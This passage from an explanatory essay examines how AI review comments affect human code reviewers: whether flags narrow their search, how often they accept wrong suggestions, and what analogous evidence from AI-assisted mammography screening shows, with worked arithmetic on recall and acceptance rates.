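The left side is what the reviewer finds beyond the AI's comments, and the right side is what she loses by rejecting correct ones. If she keeps 90% of the correct comments and finds 20% of the remaining issues, she finds more than the AI alone only when its recall is below two thirds. Above that, she finds fewer, though her review may still be worthwhile because it removes wrong comments.

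But McAleese and colleagues also found that critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to hard programming-contest problems. Given one working and one faulty solution, the contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, and the critic couldn't spot what was wrong with the failed ones.

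A more recent experiment on a related task is less favourable to AI help. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code behind them. Teams working without AI found significantly more major coding errors than teams that could use ChatGPT as an assistant. Teams in which ChatGPT worked with minimal human oversight did worst, finding fewer errors of every kind.

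In OpenAI's experiment, the model alone matched people working with it on completeness, but in Brodeur and colleagues' study, AI alone was far behind the assisted teams. Brodeur and colleagues say their result for ChatGPT with little oversight is probably a lower bound on what AI can do. Their assisted teams consulted a chatbot instead of starting from a list of comments attached to lines of code, so they may have missed errors because the conversation took time and attention. Still, the experts with AI help found fewer serious errors than those without it.

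### How good the AI has to be

The earlier formula, r × k + (1 − r) × u, shows how much recall an AI needs before its comments help a reviewer whose own search has narrowed. If h is the share of issues she finds unaided, the two totals are equal when

r = (h − u) / (k − u)

Suppose a reviewer finds 50% of the issues unaided, keeps 90% of the AI's correct comments, and finds only 20% of the issues the AI missed, which is close to the rough estimate from Tufano and colleagues' experiment. To find as many issues with the AI as without it, she needs the AI to catch (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 43%, of them. GPT-4's average recall in that experiment was 42%, so we would expect roughly no overall difference.

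The table shows how the total changes as the AI improves. The middle column assumes that her search narrows and she finds only 20% of the issues the AI misses. The next column assumes that her search doesn't narrow and that those issues are no harder for her to find than others, so she still finds 50% of them.

| AI recall | Found if her search narrows (u = 0.2) | Found if it doesn't (u = 0.5) | Lost to narrowing |
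|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 62% | 21 points |
| 43% | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 60% | 62% | 74% | 12 points |
| 80% | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| 90% | 83% | 86% | 3 points |

When the AI is weak, whether its comments help or harm depends on how much the reader narrows her search. When the AI finds 80% of the issues, she finds 76%, about 50% more than she would alone, and narrowing lowers her total by only six percentage points. Even if she stopped searching altogether, she would find more than she would alone once the AI found over 56% of the issues.

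When the AI's recall is 80%, though, the 76% she reports is less than the AI found by itself, because she has rejected a tenth of its correct comments and found few other problems. These numbers strongly support showing her the comments, but give little reason to expect her to find problems the AI missed.

The break-even point also depends on what share of the correct comments she accepts. If she accepted only 70% of them, it would rise from 43% to 60%. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms may well become that selective, and would then need a much better AI to benefit.

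### What the AI leaves behind

The main objection to this arithmetic is that it treats all issues alike, although an AI tends to miss particular kinds. If a whole company uses the same tool, the same kinds of defect can get through in one pull request after another.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows how consistent such misses can be. Claude reviewed five Python functions with one textbook defect each, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and found all five defects in every run. For defects that only someone who knows the field would recognise, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of that knowledge was needed. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, and nothing in the code indicated which method was right. In all five runs, Claude raised a concern about whether the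 data was sorted instead, and declared the implementation correct.

The text around the code can also mislead every model at once. Yang and colleagues found that all the AI reviewers approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for testing websites, because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, and reading an AI review that approves the condition gives her one more reason to believe it is correct.

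The benchmark results show how much could be lost in this way. Without AI comments, human reviewers had caught 102 (36%) of the 281 bugs that the best AI reviewer missed, and 398 (55%) of the 719 that it found. The bugs the AI missed were therefore harder for people too, and u₀ is about 0.36 rather than the 0.5 in the table.

Suppose reviewers had worked with this AI, kept 90% of its correct comments and found 20% of the bugs it missed. They would have reported about 647 of the 719 bugs the AI found, 249 more than people caught unaided. They would also have found about 56 of the 281 it missed, 46 fewer than people caught unaided. The comments would have done more harm than good only if the bugs the AI missed were, on average, more than five times as harmful as those it found. If reviewers had stopped searching entirely, they would have missed 102 bugs that people caught unaided, and the threshold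 would have been about two and a half times.

Ana's doubled discount would charge every customer the wrong price, which would cost a shop more than several confusing error messages. But the benchmark doesn't suggest that the bugs AI reviewers miss are worse on average, since they were better at finding severe bugs than minor ones.

The objection is stronger for private code, where AI reviewers find fewer bugs. Yang and colleagues judged that only 23% of the bugs in the company repositories were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. If the AI's recall on such code were 50%, the reader in the table would find 55% of the issues, only five points more than she would alone. If the issues the AI missed were also no harder for people to find than other issues, they would need to be only a third more harmful than the ones it found to cancel the benefit.

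## Whether flags pull attention away from unflagged code

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer with AI comments finds only 20% of the issues the AI missed. That figure is a rough estimate, and nobody has shown that the comments cause such a loss. The causal question is whether flagging one place makes people less likely to find a defect elsewhere when the code and its defects are the same.

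### An experiment that could answer it

A study could use Ana's checkout change and randomly assign reviewers to one of three versions of the review page. The first has an AI comment describing the crash on line 12, the second has one describing the doubled discount in the other file, and the third has no comments.

If fewer people find the doubled discount in the first version than in the third, the comment on line 12 caused the drop, because nothing else differs. The number of people who find the crash in the second version shows whether the result holds for more than one defect. This comparison is difficult with real AI reviews because an AI tends to miss the harder defects, so here the unflagged defect is chosen at random.

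Detections of the missing address check should be counted separately, because a comment on line 12 could prime people to notice it while making them less likely to find the doubled discount.

Eye tracking would help explain any drop in the number of unflagged bugs that reviewers find. One reviewer might narrow her search and never open the second file. Another might read the line that mistakenly subtracts the discount a second time, feel a slight doubt, and move on because the AI didn't flag it.

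Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose each reviewer sees code with six defects, the AI comments flag either three of them or none, and the comments lower the share of unflagged defects found from 40% to 30%. The same power calculation as before gives about 353 judgements per condition, or 118 reviewers with comments and 59 without. Both numbers rise once we allow for several judgements coming from the same person.

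Searches in December 2026 found no code review study that randomises which defects the comments flag. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey-based study of AI-written pull requests, still lists reviewers' automation bias as a subject for future controlled studies. The closest study is Spadini and colleagues' experiment on reminders, which randomised whether a comment appeared. However, the comment always described the same defect, and participants thought a person had written it.

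### How reviewers divide their attention

Reviewers spread their attention unevenly even without AI comments. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 people, most of them software developers, review a change to five Java files of similar length. The change contained two bugs. One denied some customers a discount promised in the documentation, and the other, a missing "break" statement, overcharged for shipping to the UK. The experimenters put one bug in the first file and the other in the last, and randomized which came first.

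When the discount bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. For the shipping bug the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the first file was visible on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. More than 70% of participants thought the position of the bugs had made no difference to them.

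This would fit with attention running out during a review, although the pattern is clear for only one of the two bugs. Fregnan and colleagues found the same pattern in 219,476 pull requests from live projects, where later files received fewer comments even after accounting for the size of the changes and for test files. If attention is limited, time spent checking an AI comment in the first file could leave less attention for the last one.

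However, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that knowing about one defect stops people from looking for others. Half of the reviewers who found the discount bug also found the shipping bug, compared with 44% of those who missed the discount bug, a difference that chance could easily explain. This evidence is weak because careful reviewers tend to find both bugs, which could hide a tendency to stop after the first.

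Directing reviewers' attention to one part of the code doesn't always make them miss more bugs elsewhere. Bacchelli's *Code review effectiveness* describes an experiment in which some reviewers saw the test code before the production code and others saw it after. Those who saw the test code first were far more likely to find the bug in it, and just as likely to find the bugs in the production code. They may have had attention to spare, or they may have taken longer.

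The best gaze data on code comes from *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking experiment on code labelled as written by a language model. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the experimenters labelled some segments as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each label gave a time and the supposed prompt, and the editor highlighted the segment. Each segment was labelled for some participants and not for others, so the experiment could compare gaze on the same code with and without a label.

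The researchers measured fixations, when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. Participants fixated on labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line segment but by a negligible amount on very short segments. The length of their jumps didn't change, which the researchers took to mean that they read no more thoroughly.

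So a label can draw the eye to a segment, and an AI comment probably can too. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt, since 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Checking code against a comment is similar. But the label didn't indicate a defect, and the researchers didn't score the faults participants found or report whether the rest of the file got less attention. Participants had ten minutes, so spending 15 extra seconds on one segment didn't necessarily mean spending less time on another.

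According to *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers moved their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. Again, a label on the code caused the shift, not a flag.

### Cancers the software failed to mark

Radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas for much longer than programmers have. In breast screening, a reader examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancer. Biopsies and later screening show which women had cancer, so researchers can count how often readers miss the cancers that the software did not mark.

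In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks. Half the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately chose many that the software got wrong. The readers missed many more cancers than expected, so the researchers gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

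| Type of case | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers with the software caught 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. For cancers where the software marked only the wrong places, the figures were 55% and 67%, respectively.

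The comparison isn't randomised, and the table suggests the two groups differed in other ways. Readers with the software also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, although that difference could be chance. They also called back fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. Subtracting those nine points from the gaps for the visible cancers leaves 12 points for unmarked cancers and only three for those with marks elsewhere. This correction is crude, but it suggests the raw figures overstate the harm.

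A mark in the wrong place is the closest match to an AI comment that draws Ben to line 12 while the doubled discount is in another file. But the loss was larger where the software had marked nothing. This looks more like readers taking the absence of marks as reassurance than like marks pulling their attention away. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) similarly feared that people would assume the bot would have mentioned any other issue.

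Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. Readers may search an unmarked image less carefully, or they may notice something ambiguous but dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. The instructions told readers to examine the images before looking at the software's output, which would make the second explanation more likely. Some readers don't seem to have noticed how often the software was failing. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in an earlier trial, and five said the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

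Relying on silence can be reasonable. Suppose one changed file in ten contains a defect, and an AI reviewer comments on 70% of the faulty files and 30% of the sound ones. If it posts nothing on a file, the chance of a defect there falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 4.5%

A reviewer with limited time therefore has some reason to spend less of it on that file. This is harmful if she reads the file much less carefully than the drop in risk justifies, or skips it when a defect there would be unusually serious.

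In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Their eye movements changed much less. On those cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. This gives little sign that they had stopped searching, though it doesn't show whether they looked at the tumour. The AI also made them less likely to call back healthy women whom it had wrongly marked, and they correctly cleared 39% of these women with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such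 case, in which the AI's marks carried low suspicion scores. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something in that case when working alone, and only two did with AI. Readers may have treated a low score as evidence that a suspicious area was harmless.

This design removes the differences between groups of readers, but everyone worked without AI first, so practice or a general change in how willing they were to call women back could explain part of the result. The researchers called it a pilot study and urged caution in interpreting it.

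An AI's verdict can also change how a reader judges something she is already looking at. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists ratings supposedly produced by AI, on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. The first ten ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

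As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the study had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, so some of the gap may exist because the mammograms with wrong ratings were harder. It also didn't test whether the ratings made anyone overlook a second abnormality.

### A narrower search with better results

Radiologists using AI can search less of an image and still perform better. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms contained cancer. With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4, while total reading time hardly changed.

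This is direct evidence that flags concentrate attention, and accuracy improved. The score for how well the radiologists' ratings separated cancers from healthy cases rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologists also caught 87% of cancers with AI and 82% without it, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures combine the cancers the AI marked with any it didn't, so the radiologists could have missed more of the unmarked cancers when using AI and still improved overall.

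The largest test is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% without it, and both groups had 98.5% of healthy women correctly cleared. According to The ASCO Post, AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

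The trial also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. They are roughly equivalent to bugs found after a merge. If the AI had made radiologists much worse at finding what it missed, without enough gains elsewhere, their rate should have risen. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more.

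The MASAI results don't isolate the effect of the marks. Lund University explains that the AI also gave each mammogram a risk score, which decided whether one radiologist read it or the usual two. The benefit could therefore come partly from directing the second reader to the riskiest cases.

Older software had mixed results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms that included 31 cancers missed at an earlier screening. The software marked only 16 of these, but with its help the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%. They also called back 24% of the healthy cases, up from 17%. But in everyday use, such software led to more false alarms without improving detection, according to a 2011 study of 1.6 million American mammograms that Yeager describes in *Radiology Today*.

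### From mammograms to code

We can use the mammography results to estimate how many fewer unflagged bugs code reviewers might catch when they see AI comments. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they read alone and 39% when they used the AI, or 55% as many. For the visible, unmarked cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' study, the figure is 61%. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, human reviewers without AI comments had caught 36% of the bugs that the best AI reviewer missed. If AI comments reduced that share by the same proportions, human reviewers would catch 20% to 22% of those bugs, close to the 20% assumed earlier.

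Reading cancer screening images and reviewing code both involve searching a large area with limited attention for something that is usually absent. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that cancer typically appears in fewer than 1% of screening cases, and that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Serious defects are also a small part of what code reviewers handle. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* cites earlier research in which only a minority of the changes prompted by review affected what the program did. An experiment with several defects in every file may therefore make reviewers more alert than they would be at work.

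AI comments on code may attract attention much as marks on a mammogram do. Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out in *The message matters* that marks drawn on a mammogram capture attention, which may increase over-reliance, and cover some of the tissue. An AI comment placed between two lines of code also stands out, and it pushes other code down the screen.

But a mark on a mammogram only shows the reader where to look, while a code review comment usually gives a reason. Ben can check whether the reason is correct and apply it to other lines, as he does when he finds the missing address check. Checking the reason may also take him into code that the AI didn't flag. Most participants in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* described reading from the top and following calls to other functions as they reached them. If line 12 calls a function in the second file, the comment could lead Ben towards the doubled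 discount.

Code reviewers also have more time than radiologists. The radiologists in Gommers and Verboom's study took about 30 seconds per case, while Tufano and colleagues' developers took about 40 minutes or more per program. The developers collectively commented on fewer distinct lines when they had GPT-4's review, but they had plenty of time to read the others. Reviewers can also run the code, so if Ben suspects that the discount comes off twice, he can place a test order and check the price. An automated test might catch the mistake even if he never looks at that line.

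The problem could be worse in code review than in radiology because code defects are more varied. A radiologist still knows what she is looking for when the software misses a cancer, but an AI code reviewer may miss whole categories of problem. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of instruction files, which are text files containing directions for coding agents working in a project. About 25% of the human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of the AI comments. When three AI reviewers examined changes on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns, none reproduced more than 4% of them.

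Instruction files are not program code, and AI reviewers do much better at finding bugs. But code reviewers also have to notice missing code, such as a check nobody wrote or a case nobody considered. If the AI rarely raises such problems, the absence of a comment is little evidence that there are none. These problems are also hard to study with an eye tracker, because there may be no line to look at.

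## Whether reviewers accept wrong comments and suggestions

A reviewer can read a line closely and still accept a wrong comment about it. On line 30 of Ana's change, Copilot suggests rejecting discount codes on their last valid day. Ben may study the line, find the suggestion reasonable and approve it, because the code doesn't show what the shop promised its customers.

Experimenters can plant an error in a review comment and count how many people accept it. In live projects, nobody knows for certain which comments are wrong, so researchers mostly count how many comments people act on. The results can seem contradictory at first because developers in experiments accept a lot of wrong advice, while developers at work reject most of what AI offers them.

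### Wrong suggestions in complex code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports the most direct experiment. Its 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes that included a proposed revision, meaning replacement code written in response to a reviewer's comment. The researchers showed different participants different versions, varying whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. They also took account of whether the revision was correct.

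The researchers classified accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one as appropriate compliance, accepting an incorrect one as over-compliance, and rejecting a correct one as under-compliance. Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that complex code leaves people more uncertain and so makes a ready-made answer more attractive.

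The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions or on how complexity affected them. People may still treat AI and human suggestions differently. If half the participants saw an incorrect revision, about 96 people judged one under each label. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

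Still, the result counts against the idea that reviewers accept wrong suggestions mainly because they are overly impressed by AI. They may be nearly as likely to accept a wrong suggestion from a colleague. If so, hiding the source of a comment would do little good, and the number of suggestions would matter more than who made them. In the projects that *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* examined, 57% of the conversations that AI agents started contained a suggested code change, compared with 21% of those that people started.

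Complexity doesn't explain every such mistake, however. Line 30 compares two dates, and a beginner could follow it. But Ben could misjudge the line if he doesn't know the shop's policy.

### Judging a model's assertions

In a second experiment, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could judge whether model-written assertions were correct (*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*). The experiment did not test review comments.

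An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that should be true at that point in the program. If the condition is false when the program runs, the program reports an error. Ana could add one after her discount calculation, stating that the new price is never below zero. All the assertions in the experiment checked the result of a short function.

One function took two lists and returned the elements they had in common, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned [1]. The faulty assertion for this function computed the common elements without removing repeats, so it expected [1, 1] and reported an error even though the function was right. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was right. This gap was wider than for any other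 function.

Each participant judged ten assertions drawn from 26 functions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier study, and every function had one correct and one incorrect version.

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants judged them correct | 73.9% | 51.0% |
| Participants judged them incorrect | 26.1% | 49.0% |
| Average time when the judgement was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
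| Average time when the judgement was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants judged only 49% of the incorrect assertions correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing. They had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, since they approved the correct ones more often, but not enough to offset their tendency to approve.

Participants' confidence didn't predict their accuracy. It averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models didn't predict accuracy either.

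Kaufman and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may be inclined to accept what an AI produces, or it may be harder to show that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it included no assertions written by people for comparison.

A follow-up in which ten developers thought aloud gives some support to the second explanation. One failing case is enough to show that an assertion is wrong. Developers used such a case in 18 of the 29 judgements in which they called an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a mistake and were looking for confirmation. Someone who finds an assertion plausible has little reason to look for a failing case. Ben is in the same position on line 30, where he would have to think of a customer using a code on its last day.

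### Explanations that didn't help

The assertions came with a plain-English explanation in four out of five cases. Some explanations matched the assertion exactly. Others were stricter than the assertion, left out part of it, or did both. An incomplete explanation might say that the returned elements appear in both lists and are sorted, but omit the assertion's requirement that they be unique.

Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help, but they found no overall improvement, even from accurate ones. Participants spent about 20 seconds longer on an assertion with an exact explanation than on one with none. When the explanation left something out, they did significantly worse than with an exact one. Their accuracy was 54% with incomplete explanations and 63% with none, yet they felt more confident with the incomplete ones (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

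The harm from incomplete explanations is less certain than the difference between correct and incorrect assertions. The p-value for the harm was 0.037, and the researchers didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. The difference between correct and incorrect assertions was much larger than chance would produce, though they hadn't predicted it before the analysis.

These results matter for code review because AI comments nearly always include an explanation. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, 88% of the agents' comments on human-written code identified a weakness and proposed a correction without asking a question, compared with 31% of human comments. A fluent explanation may make reviewers feel that somebody has already checked the comment.

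But judging an assertion is not quite the same as judging a review comment. Kaufman and colleagues told participants to assume that the function was correct and to judge the assertion against it, whereas Ben has to doubt both the code and the comment. A review comment is also usually in English, and Ben can ignore it, while the participants had to judge every assertion. Half of the assertions were wrong by design, and the functions were short and self-contained. Kaufman and colleagues expect the results to hold for newer models because the experiment tested people, not models. That is plausible for mistakes of the same kind, but newer models may make different kinds.

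### Which AI comments reviewers chose to publish

Reviewers at work have been much less willing to accept AI-generated comments. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) gave an assistant called RevMate to 28 reviewers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and 31 at the games company Ubisoft. The reviewers used it in their ordinary work for five or six weeks, on 587 reviews.

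RevMate used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft comments on a change and then to remove drafts that seemed irrelevant. The reviewer could add a draft to the review, with or without editing it, or ignore it and give a reason. Nobody outside the review saw the ignored drafts. At Mozilla, accepted comments appeared under RevMate's name, and at Ubisoft under the reviewer's own.

| | Mozilla | Ubisoft |
|---|---|---|
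| Comments shown to reviewers | 426 | 1,218 |
| Published | 34 (8%) | 85 (7%) |
| Not published, but useful as a tip | 62 (15%) | 250 (21%) |
| Rejected as incorrect | 142 (33%) | 184 (15%) |
| Rejected as trivial | 151 (35%) | 178 (15%) |
| Rejected for another reason, or reviewer unsure | 37 (9%) | 111 (9%) |
| Seen, but no verdict given | none | 410 (34%) |

Mozilla's reviewers called a third of the comments incorrect. Of the comments that Ubisoft's reviewers rated, they called 23% incorrect. This lower figure is hard to compare with Mozilla's, because Ubisoft's reviewers didn't have to rate every comment and left a third unrated.

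Reviewers at both companies published about 18% of the comments that suggested restructuring or tidying code, but only about 5% of those that pointed to a bug. Unlike a suggestion to tidy up, which is often a matter of taste, a claim about a bug can be plainly false. Claims about bugs made up about four fifths of RevMate's output.

At Ubisoft, where the researchers could time decisions, reviewers spent a median of 16 seconds on a comment they didn't accept and 28 seconds on one they did. Many of the comments may have been easy to dismiss, since 20 of the 37 reviewers who answered a survey wanted more relevant ones and described those they got as superficial, obvious or vague, among other complaints. But reviewers deciding this quickly could also have dismissed some correct comments. Nobody independently checked the comments, so the study doesn't show how many good ones reviewers dismissed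 or how many bad ones they published.

At Ubisoft, AI comments that reviewers accepted and published led to later revisions of the code about as often as comments that people wrote (74% compared with 73%). This is reassuring if the reviewers chose well, but a wrong comment would have reached the code's author as a colleague's opinion, giving the author less reason to question it.

### What happens to suggestions on GitHub

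On GitHub, the person who wrote a change usually sees the AI's suggestions directly and decides what to do with them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* counted 88,011 suggested code changes from AI agents and 25,673 from people. Projects adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones. The gap was almost as wide for suggestions about defects, at 16.7% against 53.7%.

Because the agents made more than three times as many suggestions as people did, about 14,600 of theirs ended up in the final code, compared with 14,500 from people. AI suggestions can therefore have substantial influence on a project despite a low adoption rate. The adopted AI suggestions also made code slightly longer and more complex on average than the adopted human ones did.

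The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later change to the same line brought the code closer to the suggestion than to the original, nobody undid the change, and the project merged the pull request. This strict definition could miss code authors who fixed the problem in their own way. It also excluded those who accepted a wrong suggestion and then undid it when a test failed, although they had made a commission error too.

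To find out why people turned suggestions down, the researchers studied 383 unadopted ones that had received a reply:

- In 28.7% of cases, the suggestion was incorrect or would have broken the code.
- In 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently.
- In 16.4%, the change was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the problem.
- In 11.2%, somebody said the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no matching change.
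- In 10.2%, the developer preferred another style or design.

Developers put off most of the rest. Some unadopted suggestions were still useful because they prompted developers to fix the code in a different way. If Ana rewrites line 12 in her own way after reading Copilot's comment, the team gains as much as if she had applied Copilot's version.

These percentages cover only the suggestions that someone answered. In at least 85% of the conversations that an agent started, no person replied. Developers may be more likely to answer a suggestion that is wrong in an interesting way than one that is useless, or they may be too busy to dispute an agent's suggestions.

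Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined such replies more closely in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. They collected 54,713 comments by three AI agents in 341 Python projects. Developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's.

These rates are much higher than 16.6%, but marking a comment as resolved only closes the discussion. A developer can do that after fixing the code or after deciding that the comment is nonsense. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* compared several agents and found that only 31.2% of the conversations they started were followed by related code changes. The projects differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but many of the resolved comments probably led to no code changes.

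Cynthia and colleagues then read 470 discussions of comments that remained unresolved. The developers said 67 of the comments (14%) were incorrect. Of these, 63 were factually wrong or raised a problem that didn't exist, and 4 relied on something the agent had made up. In another 112 cases (24%), the developers said they had written the code that way on purpose. But in 114 cases they had accepted the comment and just hadn't closed the discussion.

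The count of 67 uses a narrow definition of wrong. In 37 of the 112 deliberate decisions, the agent had objected to behaviour that the developers wanted, which is the same mistake Copilot made on line 30. In 12 other discussions, the agent asked for something that the code already did. Counting these 49 as wrong too brings the total to 116, a quarter of the discussions. This still isn't an error rate for the agents' comments in general, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply.

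The replies also suggest that knowing a project helps people resist bad advice. Cynthia and colleagues compared each project's core developers, defined as the most active fifth, with the rest. Core developers more often defended the code as a deliberate choice (29% of their discussions, against 17% for the others) and less often accepted the comment (19% against 32%). Perhaps the less active developers didn't know the reasons behind the code and gave in too readily. But their code may also have deserved more criticism, and nobody checked which of the accepted comments were right.

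### Why reviewers kept 89% in one study and 8% in another

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept 89% of GPT-4's comments, a much higher share than the 16.6% of suggestions adopted on GitHub. Some of the gap exists because keeping a comment takes less work than changing code.

The effort of changing code can't be the whole explanation, though, because RevMate's users faced nearly the same choice as the participants in the experiment. They were also reviewers deciding whether to pass on an AI's comment, without having to change any code themselves, and they published fewer than one in ten of the comments.

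One difference is that in the experiment, GPT-4's comments were included in the review by default, and participants had to delete those they didn't want. At Mozilla, RevMate's comments stayed out of the review unless the reviewer added them.

The participants in the experiment and the reviewers at Mozilla also had different things at stake. The participants had never seen the programs before and would never meet the programmers. The Mozilla reviewers had worked there for 8.5 years on average, and a foolish comment would have wasted a colleague's time. They could also recognise a false claim about their own code more easily than a newcomer.

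GPT-4's and RevMate's comments weren't equally good. In the experiment, GPT-4 had access to an entire small program. RevMate had access only to a change to a large system and the related code it requested, which leaves more room for false alarms. RevMate also commented mainly on bugs, and its users rejected most of those comments.

No study has separated these causes. A company could test one of them fairly cheaply by leaving the AI's comments in the review by default for half of its reviewers and requiring the other half to add them manually.

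### How often wrong suggestions get through

Low adoption on its own doesn't show that reviewers are good at catching mistakes. Let w be the share of an AI's suggestions that are wrong and c the share of those wrong suggestions that people accept. As before, k is the share of the correct ones that they keep. Then

share accepted overall = (1 − w) × k + w × c

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong, and three teams each accept 166 of them, the rate on GitHub.

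| | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 100) | Correct suggestions accepted (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Team that catches every mistake | 0 | 166 (18%) |
| Team that picks at random | 17 | 149 (17%) |
| Team that misses every mistake | 100 | 66 (7%) |

All three teams have an adoption rate of 16.6%. To tell them apart, we need to know how often people accept a wrong suggestion (c) and how often they accept a right one (k). The experiment on complexity and labels was designed to measure both rates. Over-compliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, which raises c, and under-compliance is rejecting a right one, which lowers k. For the assertions, people accepted 51% of wrong suggestions (c) and 74% of right ones (k).

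The adoption rate is more informative when we also know that many of the suggestions were wrong. At Mozilla, reviewers rejected 142 comments as incorrect and published 34. If all 34 published comments were also wrong, the reviewers published 34 of 176 wrong comments, or 19%. This upper limit assumes that they were right about the 142 they rejected. If only half of those were wrong, the limit rises to 32%, still well below the 51% for assertions.

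Reviewers can also be misled by comments they don't publish. Mozilla's reviewers marked 62 unpublished comments as useful tips, and some of those may have given them a false belief about the code. If we count every tip as a wrong comment that a reviewer believed, the limit rises from 19% to 40%.

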